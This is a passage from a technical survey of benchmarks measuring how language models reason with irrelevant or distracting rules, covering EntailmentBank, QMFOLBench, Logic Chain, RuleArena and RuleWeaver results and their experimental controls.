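Weir and colleagues tested it on the original multiple-choice questions, where the system picks the answer with the strongest proof. It answered 71.4% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly. Entailer, an earlier system that also works backward, scored 48.7% with a model of the same size and 73.2% with a model nearly four times as large. Entailer doesn't have to find its premises in a corpus, since it can stop at any statement its own model rates as true. These figures can't be compared with IRGR's, because choosing the right answer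 is much easier than reproducing a particular tree.

When Weir and colleagues stopped NELLIE from building pairs around retrieved sentences, accuracy fell by three to four points. They also read the proofs behind 50 correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Wrong answers most often occurred because the system found no proof of the right option. It also produced false proofs by giving a thing every property of its kind without allowing for exceptions, as with Bill the ostrich. Weir and colleagues compare this error to concluding that penguins can fly because birds can.

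Guessing the premises helps less when the system doesn't search and check repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues had language models write the premises that a hypothesis would need, then added all of them to a single query. The search picked five sentences from the 25 supplied with each EntailmentBank question. With three embedding models, the guesses raised recall at 5 by 0.1 to 0.6 points. With BM25, they lowered it from 64.4% to 56.3%, perhaps because every extra word in the query can match a distractor. The guesses helped more on MuSiQue, a set of questions about longer passages, raising recall by 6 to 9 points.

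### Later results on EntailmentBank

By 2024, models handled distractors much better, but the corpus was still difficult. In *SEER*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a T5 model of IRGR's size by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct steps. It got 40.6% of whole trees right when given only the needed sentences, 34.7% with distractors, and 12.9% from the corpus. The EntailmentWriter of that size had scored 33.5%, 20.9% and 2.4%. Adding distractors lowered SEER's score by 5.9 points, compared with 12.6 for the EntailmentWriter. Moving to the corpus lowered it by another 21.8 points, compared with 18.5, although SEER also had more correct trees to lose.

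Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the corpus condition with three prompting methods. It got between 10.5% and 11.0% of trees right, slightly fewer than IRGR, which used a far smaller model. This is weak evidence about GPT-4's reasoning, because the smaller models had trained on more than a thousand of the students' trees and could learn how the students liked to divide up a proof, which the scoring rewards. Gupta (2026), in *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, found that a language model trained to write proofs still did better on EntailmentBank than every prompting method tested.

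Other recent work uses the dataset without its search problem. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) cuts the trees into single steps. Cheng and colleagues kept whole sets of needed sentences but asked six language models from 2024 the simpler question of whether the sentences in the prompt were enough to support the hypothesis. Adding distractors to a complete set changed each model's accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

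Removing needed sentences had a much larger effect. GPT-4o correctly accepted 97.4% of the complete sets, but it also accepted 65.6% of the incomplete ones. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 83.2% of the incomplete sets. In one case, it accepted that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer when its only evidence was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 32.1% of the incomplete sets, but it also rejected 14.7% of the complete ones.

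Cheng and colleagues attribute these errors to the models filling the gaps with information from their training. Every hypothesis in EntailmentBank is a true statement of school science, so a model can accept it without using the evidence. A model could not answer a question about an unfamiliar tax rule this way. But tests of retrieval on familiar subjects can miss a failed search, because the model can still answer from memory.

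## QMFOLBench and Logic Chain, 2026: accuracy as distractor rules are added

EntailmentBank compared prompts with no distractors to prompts with about twenty, and tested school science that the models already knew. Two experiments from 2026 used rules that a model can't have memorized, and added distractors in steps to a fixed set of needed rules. Their results seem to conflict. Twenty distractors cut a model's accuracy from 77% to 50% in one experiment, but several smaller models in the other answered every question correctly among 128 distractors.

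*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier, less well controlled attempt. It used generated puzzles about a board game whose rules can conflict, with a stated order of preference among them. The two-hop puzzles came in three versions, with zero, one or two distracting facts added at each step. Models trained on the puzzles, the largest with 62 billion parameters, handled one distractor per step but did much worse with two. A 540-billion-parameter model that was given only a few worked examples lost a little accuracy with each added distractor. But each version had its own training examples, so for the trained models the training changed along with the test. The 540-billion-parameter model did poorly on these puzzles in general, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

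### How QMFOLBench builds a problem

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates logic problems of a chosen size. The problems use monadic first-order logic, in which every predicate describes a single thing. It can express "x is perishable" but not "x chases y", which RuleTaker's problems could include. Each rule has one or more conditions joined by "and", and one or more conclusions joined by "or".

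The program starts with a plain chain. For a depth of 2, it might produce these rules:

- Every imported food is perishable.
- Every perishable food is refrigerated.

It then adds width. In each round it picks a rule at random and gives it either an extra condition, with "and", or an alternative conclusion, with "or". After two rounds the rules might be:

- Every food that is imported and fresh is perishable.
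- Every perishable food is refrigerated or salted.

Depth is the number of rules in the chain, and width is the number of terms added to it. Together, the two rules imply that every food that is imported and fresh is refrigerated or salted. The program uses this combined rule to write questions whose answers it knows. Suppose a cheese is imported and not salted. Then "if the cheese is fresh, it is refrigerated" is true, and "the cheese is fresh and not refrigerated" is false. If we know only that the cheese is imported and fresh, "the cheese is refrigerated" is unknown rather than false, because the cheese could be salted instead and there is no closed-world assumption.

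The resulting test, QMFOLBench, has depths and widths of 5, 10, 15 and 20, three possible answers, and four topics (food, animals, university and mathematics). It includes three problems for each combination, or 576 in total. Each problem appears with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 distractors, which makes 2,880 tasks.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, chose meanings for the terms and wrote the problems in English. It then translated the English back into logic, and a theorem prover checked that the answer was still the intended one. Zheng and colleagues kept only the problems that passed, and found no mistranslations in a sample of 50 they read. They also shuffled the order of the premises. Because the model wrote each version of a problem separately, the wording may differ somewhat between versions, but the rules needed to solve the problem are the same.

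### Distractors that share terms with the proof

The formal definition of a distractor rule starts from a set of premises *P*, which contains the problem's rules and facts. A rule *r* that is not in *P* is a distractor if it meets two conditions:

1. It shares at least one term with *P*.
2. For every conclusion *C*, the answer (true, false or unknown) is the same under *P* as under *P* with *r* added.

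The second condition, read literally, excludes almost every new rule, because the rule is itself a possible conclusion and adding it changes its answer from unknown to true. The definition makes sense if *C* can use only the terms already in the problem. The first condition means that every distractor in QMFOLBench is a related distractor.

The program makes distractors in two ways and picks between them at random. It can copy a needed rule and replace one of its terms with a new one. For example, it could change "every food that is imported and fresh is perishable" to "every food that is organic and fresh is perishable" or "every food that is imported and fresh is expensive". It can also take one term from the needed rules and write a new rule that connects it to between one and four new terms, such as "every perishable food is wrapped or labelled".

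The new terms are what make these rules harmless. Nothing in the problem establishes that any food is organic, so the rule about organic food never applies. The rule about expensive food does apply, but no other rule uses its conclusion. (Some distractors instead assert that a thing with certain properties exists, which could change an answer, but the theorem prover would catch this.)

Distractor rules can still mislead a model whether it searches forward or backward. Working forward from the facts, it finds several rules that apply to imported, fresh food, but only one leads towards the answer. Working backward from "perishable", it finds several rules with that conclusion, some with conditions that the facts can never satisfy. The irrelevant chains of rules are short, though, because each distractor introduces its own new terms, so a useless conclusion seldom leads to another. A real tax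 code or baggage policy can have irrelevant branches many steps long.

### Accuracy with 0 to 20 distractors

Zheng and colleagues tested eight configurations of models from 2025 and early 2026. Guessing would get 33%.

| Model | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 1.7 |
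| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 82.1% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 63.0% | 60.9% | 54.9% | 54.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 66.1% | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 69.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% | 50.4% | 26.4 |

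Every model was less accurate with twenty distractors than with none, with losses ranging from under one percentage point to more than 26. Among the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from two errors in 576 problems to seven, an increase that could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning went from 11 to 21. Qwen3-32B went from 134 errors to 286.

Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 write out its reasoning before answering raised its accuracy by 4.7 points with no distractors and by 23.6 points with twenty. For GPT-5.4 the benefit grew from 30.0 points to 41.7. So written reasoning seems to protect against distractors as well as help with the problem itself. It isn't enough on its own, since Qwen3-32B also reasoned before answering and lost the most accuracy. Reasoning also takes many tokens, with Qwen3.5-27B using nearly 15,000 per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 12,500, while the prompts averaged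 about 860. Distractors increased token use further.

Some answers changed from wrong to right when distractors were added. For example, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning wrongly called one statement about animals unknown when the prompt had no distractors, but correctly called it false when there were five. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors sometimes prompt a model to think more deeply. The changes could also be random variation. The researchers took only one answer per task and ran several models, including GPT-5.4, with a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, so some answers would have changed if they had repeated the same prompt.

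Accuracy also varied by topic, even though the logic was the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on problems about universities and 77.9% on problems about mathematics. In one mathematics problem, a premise makes every natural number a multiple of 2, and the question is whether no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of two). The premises leave this unknown. The model reasoned that Mersenne numbers are odd, which is true but not among the premises, and answered "true". As with EntailmentBank, some apparent reasoning from the prompt draws on the model's own knowledge.

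### The control for text length

Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer, so the drop in accuracy might come from the length alone. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, the model whose accuracy had dropped the most. Using the model's own tokenizer, they found that problems with twenty distractors were on average 603 tokens longer than the same problems with none. They then appended 600 tokens of placeholder text ("Unimportant Content") to each of the 576 problems without distractors and ran the model again.

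The model scored 75.7%, compared with 76.7% on the original problems, a difference of six problems out of 576. It scored 50.4% with twenty distractor rules of about the same total length. Length therefore accounts for about one of the 26 points this model lost with the distractor rules. RuleArena includes a similar control with tax rules.

The control used placeholder text that contained no rules, so a model could easily ignore it. Twenty unrelated rules would have been a harder comparison, and would have shown whether accuracy fell because there were more rules or because the added rules shared terms with the proof. The control also didn't test the effect of spacing, since the placeholder text came after the problem, while the distractors were shuffled among the needed rules and pushed them further apart.

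Scattering the needed sentences through a prompt can by itself lower accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, prompts containing one target problem and several others of the same kind. Mixing the sentences of all the problems together, without adding any text, lowered average accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1% on arithmetic word problems and from 97.9% to 83.7% on chains in which one thing turns into another. Arithmetic stories depend on the order of events more than logical rules do, so mixing should affect QMFOLBench's problems less. But some of Qwen3-32B's 26-point drop may still be due to the distance between the needed rules.

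### Logic Chain: up to 128 unrelated distractors

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, used a much simpler problem and many more distractors. Every problem has the same four-step chain: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on to X4. Given X0 as a fact, the model must classify X4 as true, false or indeterminate. The actual prompts replace the X's with random strings of characters, so a model can't use outside knowledge.

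Each distractor is a rule of the same form, such as "if Y0 then Y1", whose terms are meant to appear nowhere in the chain. The number of distractors doubles from 1 to 128, at which point the prompt has 132 rules and 97% of them are irrelevant. In QMFOLBench, twenty distractors make up between half and four fifths of the rules.

Islam and colleagues ran 16 open-weight models on their own computers. Nine were reasoning models, which could write thousands of tokens before answering, and seven were instruction-tuned models limited to 128 tokens of output. Each model answered the same 20 prompts at each level. If a model got 18 or fewer right (below 95%), they recorded that level as its breaking point and usually stopped testing the model.

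Nine of the 16 never reached a breaking point. Among those with a perfect score at 128 distractors were Qwen3.5-9B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). Phi-4-reasoning-plus was perfect as well, and it accounts for two of the 16 entries because they ran it on two different machines. The other seven models did reach a breaking point. For five of them, the results were:

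| Model | Distractors at the breaking point | Accuracy there | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 64 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 128 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 128 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Phi-4-mini | 128 | 80% | 58% to 92% |

Granite 3.3 8B and another small version of DeepSeek-R1 also fell below 95% at 128, but by less. Neither a model's size nor its ability to reason at length predicted the results well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023 that could not reason at length, stayed at 95% or above throughout, and DeepSeek-R1 14B did worst.

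Each level has only 20 prompts, so the uncertainty is large. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which do not shrink to zero width when a score is perfect. For a perfect score on *n* prompts, the lower end is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), so 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

The breaking points are even less reliable. A model whose true accuracy was 95% at every level would get 18 or fewer of 20 right at any given level about 26% of the time, so it would have about a 91% chance of "breaking" at one or more of the eight levels. Chance could well explain Llama 3.1's 18 out of 20, but not DeepSeek-R1 14B's 13 out of 20. It also wouldn't put five of the seven breaking points at the highest level, because it would produce early ones at least as often. Unrelated distractors do seem to hurt some small models, but it takes around a hundred of them.

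### When the premises contradict each other

The same models did far worse on a version in which Islam and colleagues used a five-step chain and added a statement that one of its intermediate terms was false. For example, the prompt might include X0 as a fact, two rules that together imply X2, and a statement that X2 is false. They counted "indeterminate" as the correct answer.

All seven instruction-tuned models scored zero or almost zero. Most of their answers followed the chain and ignored the contradiction. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. gpt-oss-20b and the version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B tied for the top score, each with a confidence interval of 57% to 84%. The prompt contained only one distractor, so the number of distractors doesn't explain these scores. Four of the smaller reasoning models detected the contradiction more often when it came after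 the chain than before it, but two of the larger ones did the opposite.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. The prompt did not include an instruction to answer "indeterminate" when the premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer. Still, a contradiction can be a sign that retrieval missed an exception, as with Bill the ostrich, and most of these models would have overlooked it.

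The contradiction test also reveals a weakness in the distractor test, where the correct answer was always "true". A model that always answered "true" would score 100% with any number of distractors and 0% on contradictions. Gemma 3 got exactly these scores, and Mistral Small was one trial away from them. Their perfect scores with 128 distractors are therefore weak evidence that they found the right four rules. The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing because the model answered "indeterminate" to 29 of the 40 contradictory prompts but never did so with 128 distractors.

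With no distractors, most of the 16 models followed chains of 128 steps almost perfectly, but in the Prolog experiment by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, most models were close to guessing beyond ten hops. A test that uses only straight chains with true conclusions may not measure the same ability as the Prolog experiment.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is in the distractors. In Logic Chain, only one rule begins with X0, only one with X1, and so on, so a model can solve the problem by repeatedly looking up the rule that matches its latest conclusion, and no distractor ever matches. In QMFOLBench, several rules match at many of the steps, so the model has to explore some of them or look ahead.

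Other experiments support this explanation by varying how closely the distractors were related to the question while keeping the needed statements the same. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant statements to 500 generated arithmetic word problems. If a question asked how many telescopes Bernhard has, the added statements could mention telescopes, Bernhard, telescopes belonging to someone such as Bernhard's son, or none of these. Models were less accurate when the irrelevant statements shared a name or an object with the question.

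Each set of problems was also compared with problems of the same length in which every statement was needed. This is a stricter control than placeholder text, because the model had to use the extra statements. On the problems with the largest number of irrelevant statements, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 50.1%, compared with 65.4% on the equally long problems with none. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.0% and 52.4%, respectively.

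DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model tested, fell only from 99.4% accuracy with no irrelevant statements to 97.6% with the most. But it did more unnecessary work when those statements were related to the question. The share of calculations in its correct solutions that were needed dropped from 89% when the irrelevant statements had nothing in common with the question to 68% when they shared both kinds of term with it. Related distractors may therefore make strong models reason longer before they cause wrong answers, which would fit Gemini 3.1 Pro's small losses and high token counts. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also describes longer reasoning with similar-looking passages, but with lower accuracy.

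Gupta and colleagues also varied how similar the other problems in the prompt were to the target. Greater similarity lowered accuracy on arithmetic and even more on analogies, where each additional problem suggests a rival rule. It made no difference on multi-step chains, because the names in the question still identified the right chain even when the others involved the same kinds of thing. So a distractor can closely resemble the needed rules and do little harm as long as it doesn't connect to them, but QMFOLBench's distractors are designed to connect.

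The core problems also differ in difficulty. Logic Chain's core problem has four steps with one condition each. QMFOLBench's have 5 to 20 steps, with 5 to 20 extra terms, and Qwen3-32B got almost a quarter of them wrong even without distractors. Distractors may lower accuracy more when a problem is already near the limit of what a model can do. QMFOLBench could test this, since it has 36 tasks for each combination of depth, width and number of distractors. But the published results give accuracy either by depth and width or by number of distractors, averaged over the other, so they don't show whether distractors lower accuracy more on the harder problems.

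The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because Logic Chain used mostly weaker models and got better results. No model was tested in both papers, but each tested a version of Qwen3.5. In QMFOLBench, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 97.2% to 87.8% with twenty related distractors, while in Logic Chain the smaller Qwen3.5-9B got 20 out of 20 with 128 unrelated ones. (A model with a true accuracy of 87.8% would get 20 out of 20 by luck about 7% of the time.) The choice of model does matter within QMFOLBench, where the same distractors lowered one model's accuracy by less than a point and another's by 26 points.

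Finally, QMFOLBench has equal numbers of true, false and unknown statements, while Logic Chain asked only about true ones. Most models were most accurate on the true statements in QMFOLBench. Averaged over all numbers of distractors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 98.0% of the true statements but only 67.5% of the false ones. Most of its errors on the false statements were answers of "unknown". Five of the eight configurations scored at least 98% on true statements, so if QMFOLBench had asked only about those, distractors would have seemed to have almost no effect on these five.

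The data therefore rule out weaker models as the cause of the gap and largely rule out length, at least for Qwen3-32B and a few hundred extra tokens. The experiments by Opedal and colleagues show that the relatedness of distractors has an effect of its own. But QMFOLBench and Logic Chain also differ in the difficulty of the core problem and the mix of answers, so it is unknown how much of the gap each of these three differences explains. Adding unrelated rules to QMFOLBench's problems and related ones to Logic Chain's would answer much of this question.

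### Distractors chosen by a search

Most of the irrelevant rules that a search returns are related distractors. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) chose its distractors by searching SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with more than 350,000 formal statements relating conditions, body parts and procedures. Most of these statements work as rules, for example that everything in one class also belongs to another.

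Each problem started with the smallest set of rules that proves its conclusion. An embedding model ranked other rules by how close their meaning was to the conclusion, and the closest ones that played no part in any proof became the distractors. OpenAI's o4-mini had to pick out the needed rules and write a proof, which a program checked step by step.

| Distractors per needed rule | Answers in the required format | Correct proofs among those |
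|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| 20 | 61.7% | 56.0% |

If answers in the wrong format count as failures, the share of correct proofs fell from about 74% to 35%. At the highest level, a proof that needed ten rules had 200 distractors, ten times the maximum in QMFOLBench. The share of correct individual steps fell much less, from 92.3% to 88.6%. The model also became worse at picking the right rules. The overlap between the rules it selected and the rules it needed (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) fell from 99.5% to 79.0%.

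Some of the loss may have come from the 5,000-token limit on each answer, since a model that examines more candidates needs more tokens. Yang and colleagues also did not test a version with unrelated rules, so their results combine the effects of relatedness, quantity and length. The combined effect is the relevant one for deciding how many rules a search should return, because returning more rules increases all three.

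## RuleArena and RuleWeaver: finding the applicable rules in written policies

Written policies are less orderly than generated logic. They mix fee tables with definitions, exceptions and clauses that determine which other clauses take precedence, and a rule that is irrelevant to one customer may apply to the next. Two tests, RuleArena from December 2024 and RuleWeaver from August 2026, take their rules from real documents. Their largest rule sets are roughly 20,000 tokens, or about 2% of a million-token window, so current models have every rule they need in the prompt even when they get a problem wrong.

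### Baggage fees, basketball trades and tax forms

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) collects 95 rules on airline baggage, tax and basketball. The baggage rules come from American Airlines' policy and the tax rules from US Internal Revenue Service forms. The basketball rules come mostly from the labour agreement of the NBA, the North American league. That agreement is 676 pages long, so *RULEARENA* includes only the most common provisions on salaries, contracts and trades.

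| Subject | Rules | Average tokens per rule | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 10 | 376 | The total cost of a ticket and checked bags |
| NBA | 54 | 398 | Whether any proposed signing or trade breaks a rule |
| Tax | 31 | 359 | The tax someone owes or has overpaid |

These rules are nearly twenty times as long as the sentences in synthetic logic problems, because a whole fee table or a tax form line with its instructions counts as one rule.

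For the airline and tax problems, a program generated random passengers and taxpayers. Scripts that encode the policy then calculated the correct answers. NBA deals vary too much for this approach, so people who knew the league's rules invented the teams, players and transactions, decided whether each deal was legal, and listed the relevant rules. Problems become harder with more bags, tax forms, or teams and transactions. There are 816 problems, and the prompt for each contains the reference rules for its subject.

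A small airline problem shows how the rules combine. Suppose a passenger with a $300 ticket checks two bags, and the second is slightly too heavy and much too large. With made-up prices, the calculation needs six rules:

1. The first bag costs $40.
2. The second bag costs $45.
3. The surcharge for an overweight bag is $30.
4. The surcharge for an oversize bag is $200.
5. If a bag is both overweight and oversize, only the higher surcharge applies.
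6. The total is the ticket plus all the fees that apply.

The correct total is $585. A model that misses rule 5 adds both surcharges and gets $615, even though it has read every price correctly. Zhou and colleagues found this error often. In the example they print, the model answered $230 instead of the correct $200.

RuleArena scores each answer in four ways. Recall is the share of needed rules that the model applied, here five out of six, or 83%. (This differs from recall at *k*, which counts the needed rules that a search returns.) Application correctness is the share of applied rules that the model applied correctly, and precision is the share of applied rules that the problem needed. Both could be 100% here even though the answer, $615, is wrong. Accuracy depends only on the final answer, so it is zero. GPT-4o identified which rules a model had applied by reading the answer and filling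 in a structured record.

### Which rules the models missed

Of the ten airline rules, the one about the higher surcharge had the lowest recall. Most of the other rules that models often missed, such as the surcharge for oversize bags, also apply only under certain conditions. A base fee that is part of every problem is much harder to overlook.

In the NBA problems, models also confused similar rules. A team over the salary cap, the league's limit on a team's total pay, can still sign players under certain exceptions. One of these, the mid-level exception, has three versions for teams in different financial positions, and models sometimes applied the wrong one. The other two versions are related distractors that were already in the league's rules. Averaged over the NBA rules, recall was 31% and precision was 50%.

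By contrast, every model had 100% precision on airline and tax problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the clarity of those rules. The scoring may also have contributed, because GPT-4o's record for these two subjects followed the steps of the correct calculation and so was unlikely to include an irrelevant rule.

Adding a solved problem to the prompt led the models to apply two rules they had been missing, but they usually applied one of them inappropriately. Without the solved problem, they never applied a rule about contracts for players over 38. With it, they applied the rule in 35% of the problems that needed it, and 76% of their uses were appropriate. They also began to apply a rule about how much salary room a free agent takes up, going from none of the problems that needed it to 23%, but only 20% of those uses were appropriate.

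### Tax forms filled with zeros

It is hard to test the effect of irrelevant rules in a real policy, because adding or removing a rule can change what the policy requires. Zhou and colleagues got round this with tax forms. They took the easiest tax problems and ran five models under three conditions:

- **Standard:** the original prompt.
- **Distractor:** the original prompt followed by extra tax forms in which every amount is zero.
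- **Placeholder:** the original prompt with an equivalent amount of meaningless text on its blank lines.

A business income form containing only zeros adds nothing to anyone's tax, so its rules cannot affect the answer. But the extra forms significantly lowered the accuracy of all five models, while the meaningless text lowered it only slightly. The drop in accuracy therefore came mainly from the forms' content rather than their length.

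The length control in QMFOLBench gave the same result with the positions reversed (filler at the end, distractors scattered), so position is unlikely to explain both results.

The comparison has a weakness, though. The prompt tells the model to calculate every field marked as blank. If the extra forms had such fields, the model had to work out a series of zeros and carry them to the main form, which gave it more chances to make a mistake, whereas it could skip the filler. The experiment may therefore measure errors from checking irrelevant rules as well as errors from being distracted by them. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a person often has to read a tax form to learn that it doesn't apply.

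### Scores from 2024 and from 2026

RuleArena's original scores, from five models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now mainly of historical interest. With a solved example in the prompt, the best accuracy on the easiest problems was 32% for airline, 58% for NBA and 64% for tax. On the hardest problems, it was 11%, 26% and 0%, respectively.

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on 80 difficult problems from the airline set. The models either answered directly or wrote a Prolog program to calculate the answer.

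| Model | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 2.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.4% | 40.2% | 52.3% |

The airline policy takes only about 3,600 tokens, so prompt length explains little of the low scores. Every problem uses the same policy, so the example programs probably contain a correct translation of much of it, which a model can reuse. The large gains from examples suggest that the main difficulty was turning the policy into an exact procedure.

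An error analysis by Dou and colleagues supports this. It covered problems that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt. When the models wrote airline programs without examples, 75% of the errors were in arithmetic or thresholds, and only 12% came from using the wrong rule. On questions about state housing law, at least 93% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. The statutes in those problems averaged just 588 tokens, so models can evidently pick the wrong rule even from a page of text.

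*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, put the rules in a file instead of the prompt and let models search it with ordinary command-line tools. All the rules were in that one file, whereas a company's policies are often spread over many documents that an agent must search. On difficult tax problems, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60%, while that of Qwen3.5-35B, a much smaller open model, fell from 34% to 11%. The models could also run Python code, so the search may not account for all of GPT-5.2's gain.

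*DEONTICBENCH* and *DAR* report different scores for models answering directly, which makes these comparisons less certain. For GPT-5.2 on difficult tax problems, *DEONTICBENCH* reports 20.7% and *DAR* reports 30.3%. The gap is far larger on airline problems, where *DEONTICBENCH* reports 28.4% for GPT-5.1 and 29.9% for GPT-5.2, while *DAR* reports 86.3% and 2.5%.

### How RuleWeaver complicates a rule

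The complexity of RuleArena's rules depends on the sources they come from. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom also built RuleWorld, added complications themselves to see which complications cause trouble. They had a language model extract 11,145 simple if-then rules from government reports, contracts, how-to guides and narrative texts, and kept 200. One rule is that if a fish tank lacks a bubbler, the water becomes acidic.

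Another language model then changed each rule in up to six ways. The examples below show how these changes affect the rule "If a fee is overdue, it accrues interest." The exception comes from one of RuleWeaver's cases, and the other versions are illustrations.

| Change | Effect | The rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Widens a specific term | If a fee or any other debt is overdue, it accrues interest. |
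| Additive | Adds a condition or a duty | If a fee is overdue and the client has received an invoice, it accrues interest. |
| Negate | Reverses the condition, the outcome or both | If a fee is not overdue, it does not accrue interest. |
| Exception | Names a case in which the rule doesn't apply | If a fee is overdue, it accrues interest, unless a written forbearance agreement is in effect. |
| Conflict | Adds an incompatible outcome that takes priority | If a fee is overdue, it accrues interest, but if the firm billed the client by mistake, it must cancel the fee. |
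| Ironclad | Adds a requirement that always holds | If a fee is overdue, it accrues interest, and the firm must in every case keep a record of the debt. |

(In a forbearance agreement, a creditor agrees to hold off on collecting a debt.)

Each rule went through four rounds of changes, drawn at random from the first three types. A fifth round produced four versions, one with an exception, one with a conflict, one with an ironclad requirement, and one with another change from the first three types. The average rule length grew from 18 words to 71.

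To write a scenario, the language model took five of these rules, planned how the conclusion of one would feed into another, and wrote a story with the facts that trigger them. The five rules come from one source, such as contracts, in half of the 96 scenarios and from several sources in the rest. The scenarios average 753 words, and each ends with one question. The model under test gets the scenario and 200 rules, of which 195 are distractors, and must cite each rule it uses by number.

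Yu and colleagues measured recall as the share of the five needed rules that the model cited. They also measured how many of the cited rules it applied correctly, which they called precision, a term RuleArena defines differently. For a third score, another language model graded the whole answer out of 100 on nine criteria, giving full marks or nothing for each. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 with those of human graders, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 between pairs of humans.

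### Scores with 195 distractors

The 11 models were from 2026 or shortly before. These are the results for five of them and the average for all 11:

| Model | Recall, one source | Recall, several sources | Score, one source | Score, several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 52.1% | 53.8 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 62.5% | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 72.9% | 59.2% | 32.5 | 28.5 |
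| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.0% | 52.1% | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 48.3% | 39.6% | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 64.8% | 52.9% | 38.7 | 34.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 53.8, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is within the margin of error. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest recall, citing slightly more of the needed rules than GPT-5.5, but it scored more than 20 points lower. It correctly applied only 55% of the rules it cited, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5.

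These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Yu and colleagues turned off reasoning wherever they could and set it to low for Gemini. In QMFOLBench, reasoning helped more when the prompt contained distractors.

Average recall fell by 11.9 points when the needed rules came from several sources. One possible reason is that a shared topic narrows the search. Each source supplied a quarter of the rules, so in a scenario based only on contracts, a model could easily exclude most of the rules from other sources. But the two halves use different scenarios, and those with mixed sources may be harder in other ways.

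The length of the longest chain of rules affected scores more than the mix of sources did. Every scenario needs five rules, but they can form longer or shorter chains. The average score was 68.1 when the longest chain had two steps, 40.0 with three, and 31.2 with four.

### What a missed exception does to a decision

In the case about overdue fees, the creditor had promised by email to draft a forbearance agreement, but no agreement existed yet, so the exception did not apply and the fees accrued interest. The model correctly identified that there was no written agreement but applied the exception backwards and answered that the lack of an agreement stopped the interest.

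Reading an exception backwards and overlooking it lead to different decisions:

| | Agreement in effect | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | No interest | Interest |
| Model overlooks the exception | Interest (wrong) | Interest (right) |
| Model reverses the exception | Interest (wrong) | No interest (wrong) |

A model that overlooks an exception still gets every ordinary case right. The error therefore barely affects the score on a test with few exceptional cases, and all the harm falls on the people the exception was meant for. With the baggage rules, a model that ignores the clause limiting the charge to the higher surcharge gets most passengers' fees right but overcharges anyone whose bag is both too heavy and too large. A reversed exception is easier to notice in testing because it gives the wrong result for everyone.

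In RuleWeaver, models did badly on all six types of rule. On average, they cited and correctly applied 34.6% of the rules whose final change was an exception, the lowest figure for any type. The highest average was 42.7%, for conflicts. The best model on exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 42.7%. The average for negated rules was 35.7%, but the scenarios include only 82 rules with exceptions, too few to make much of a one-point difference.

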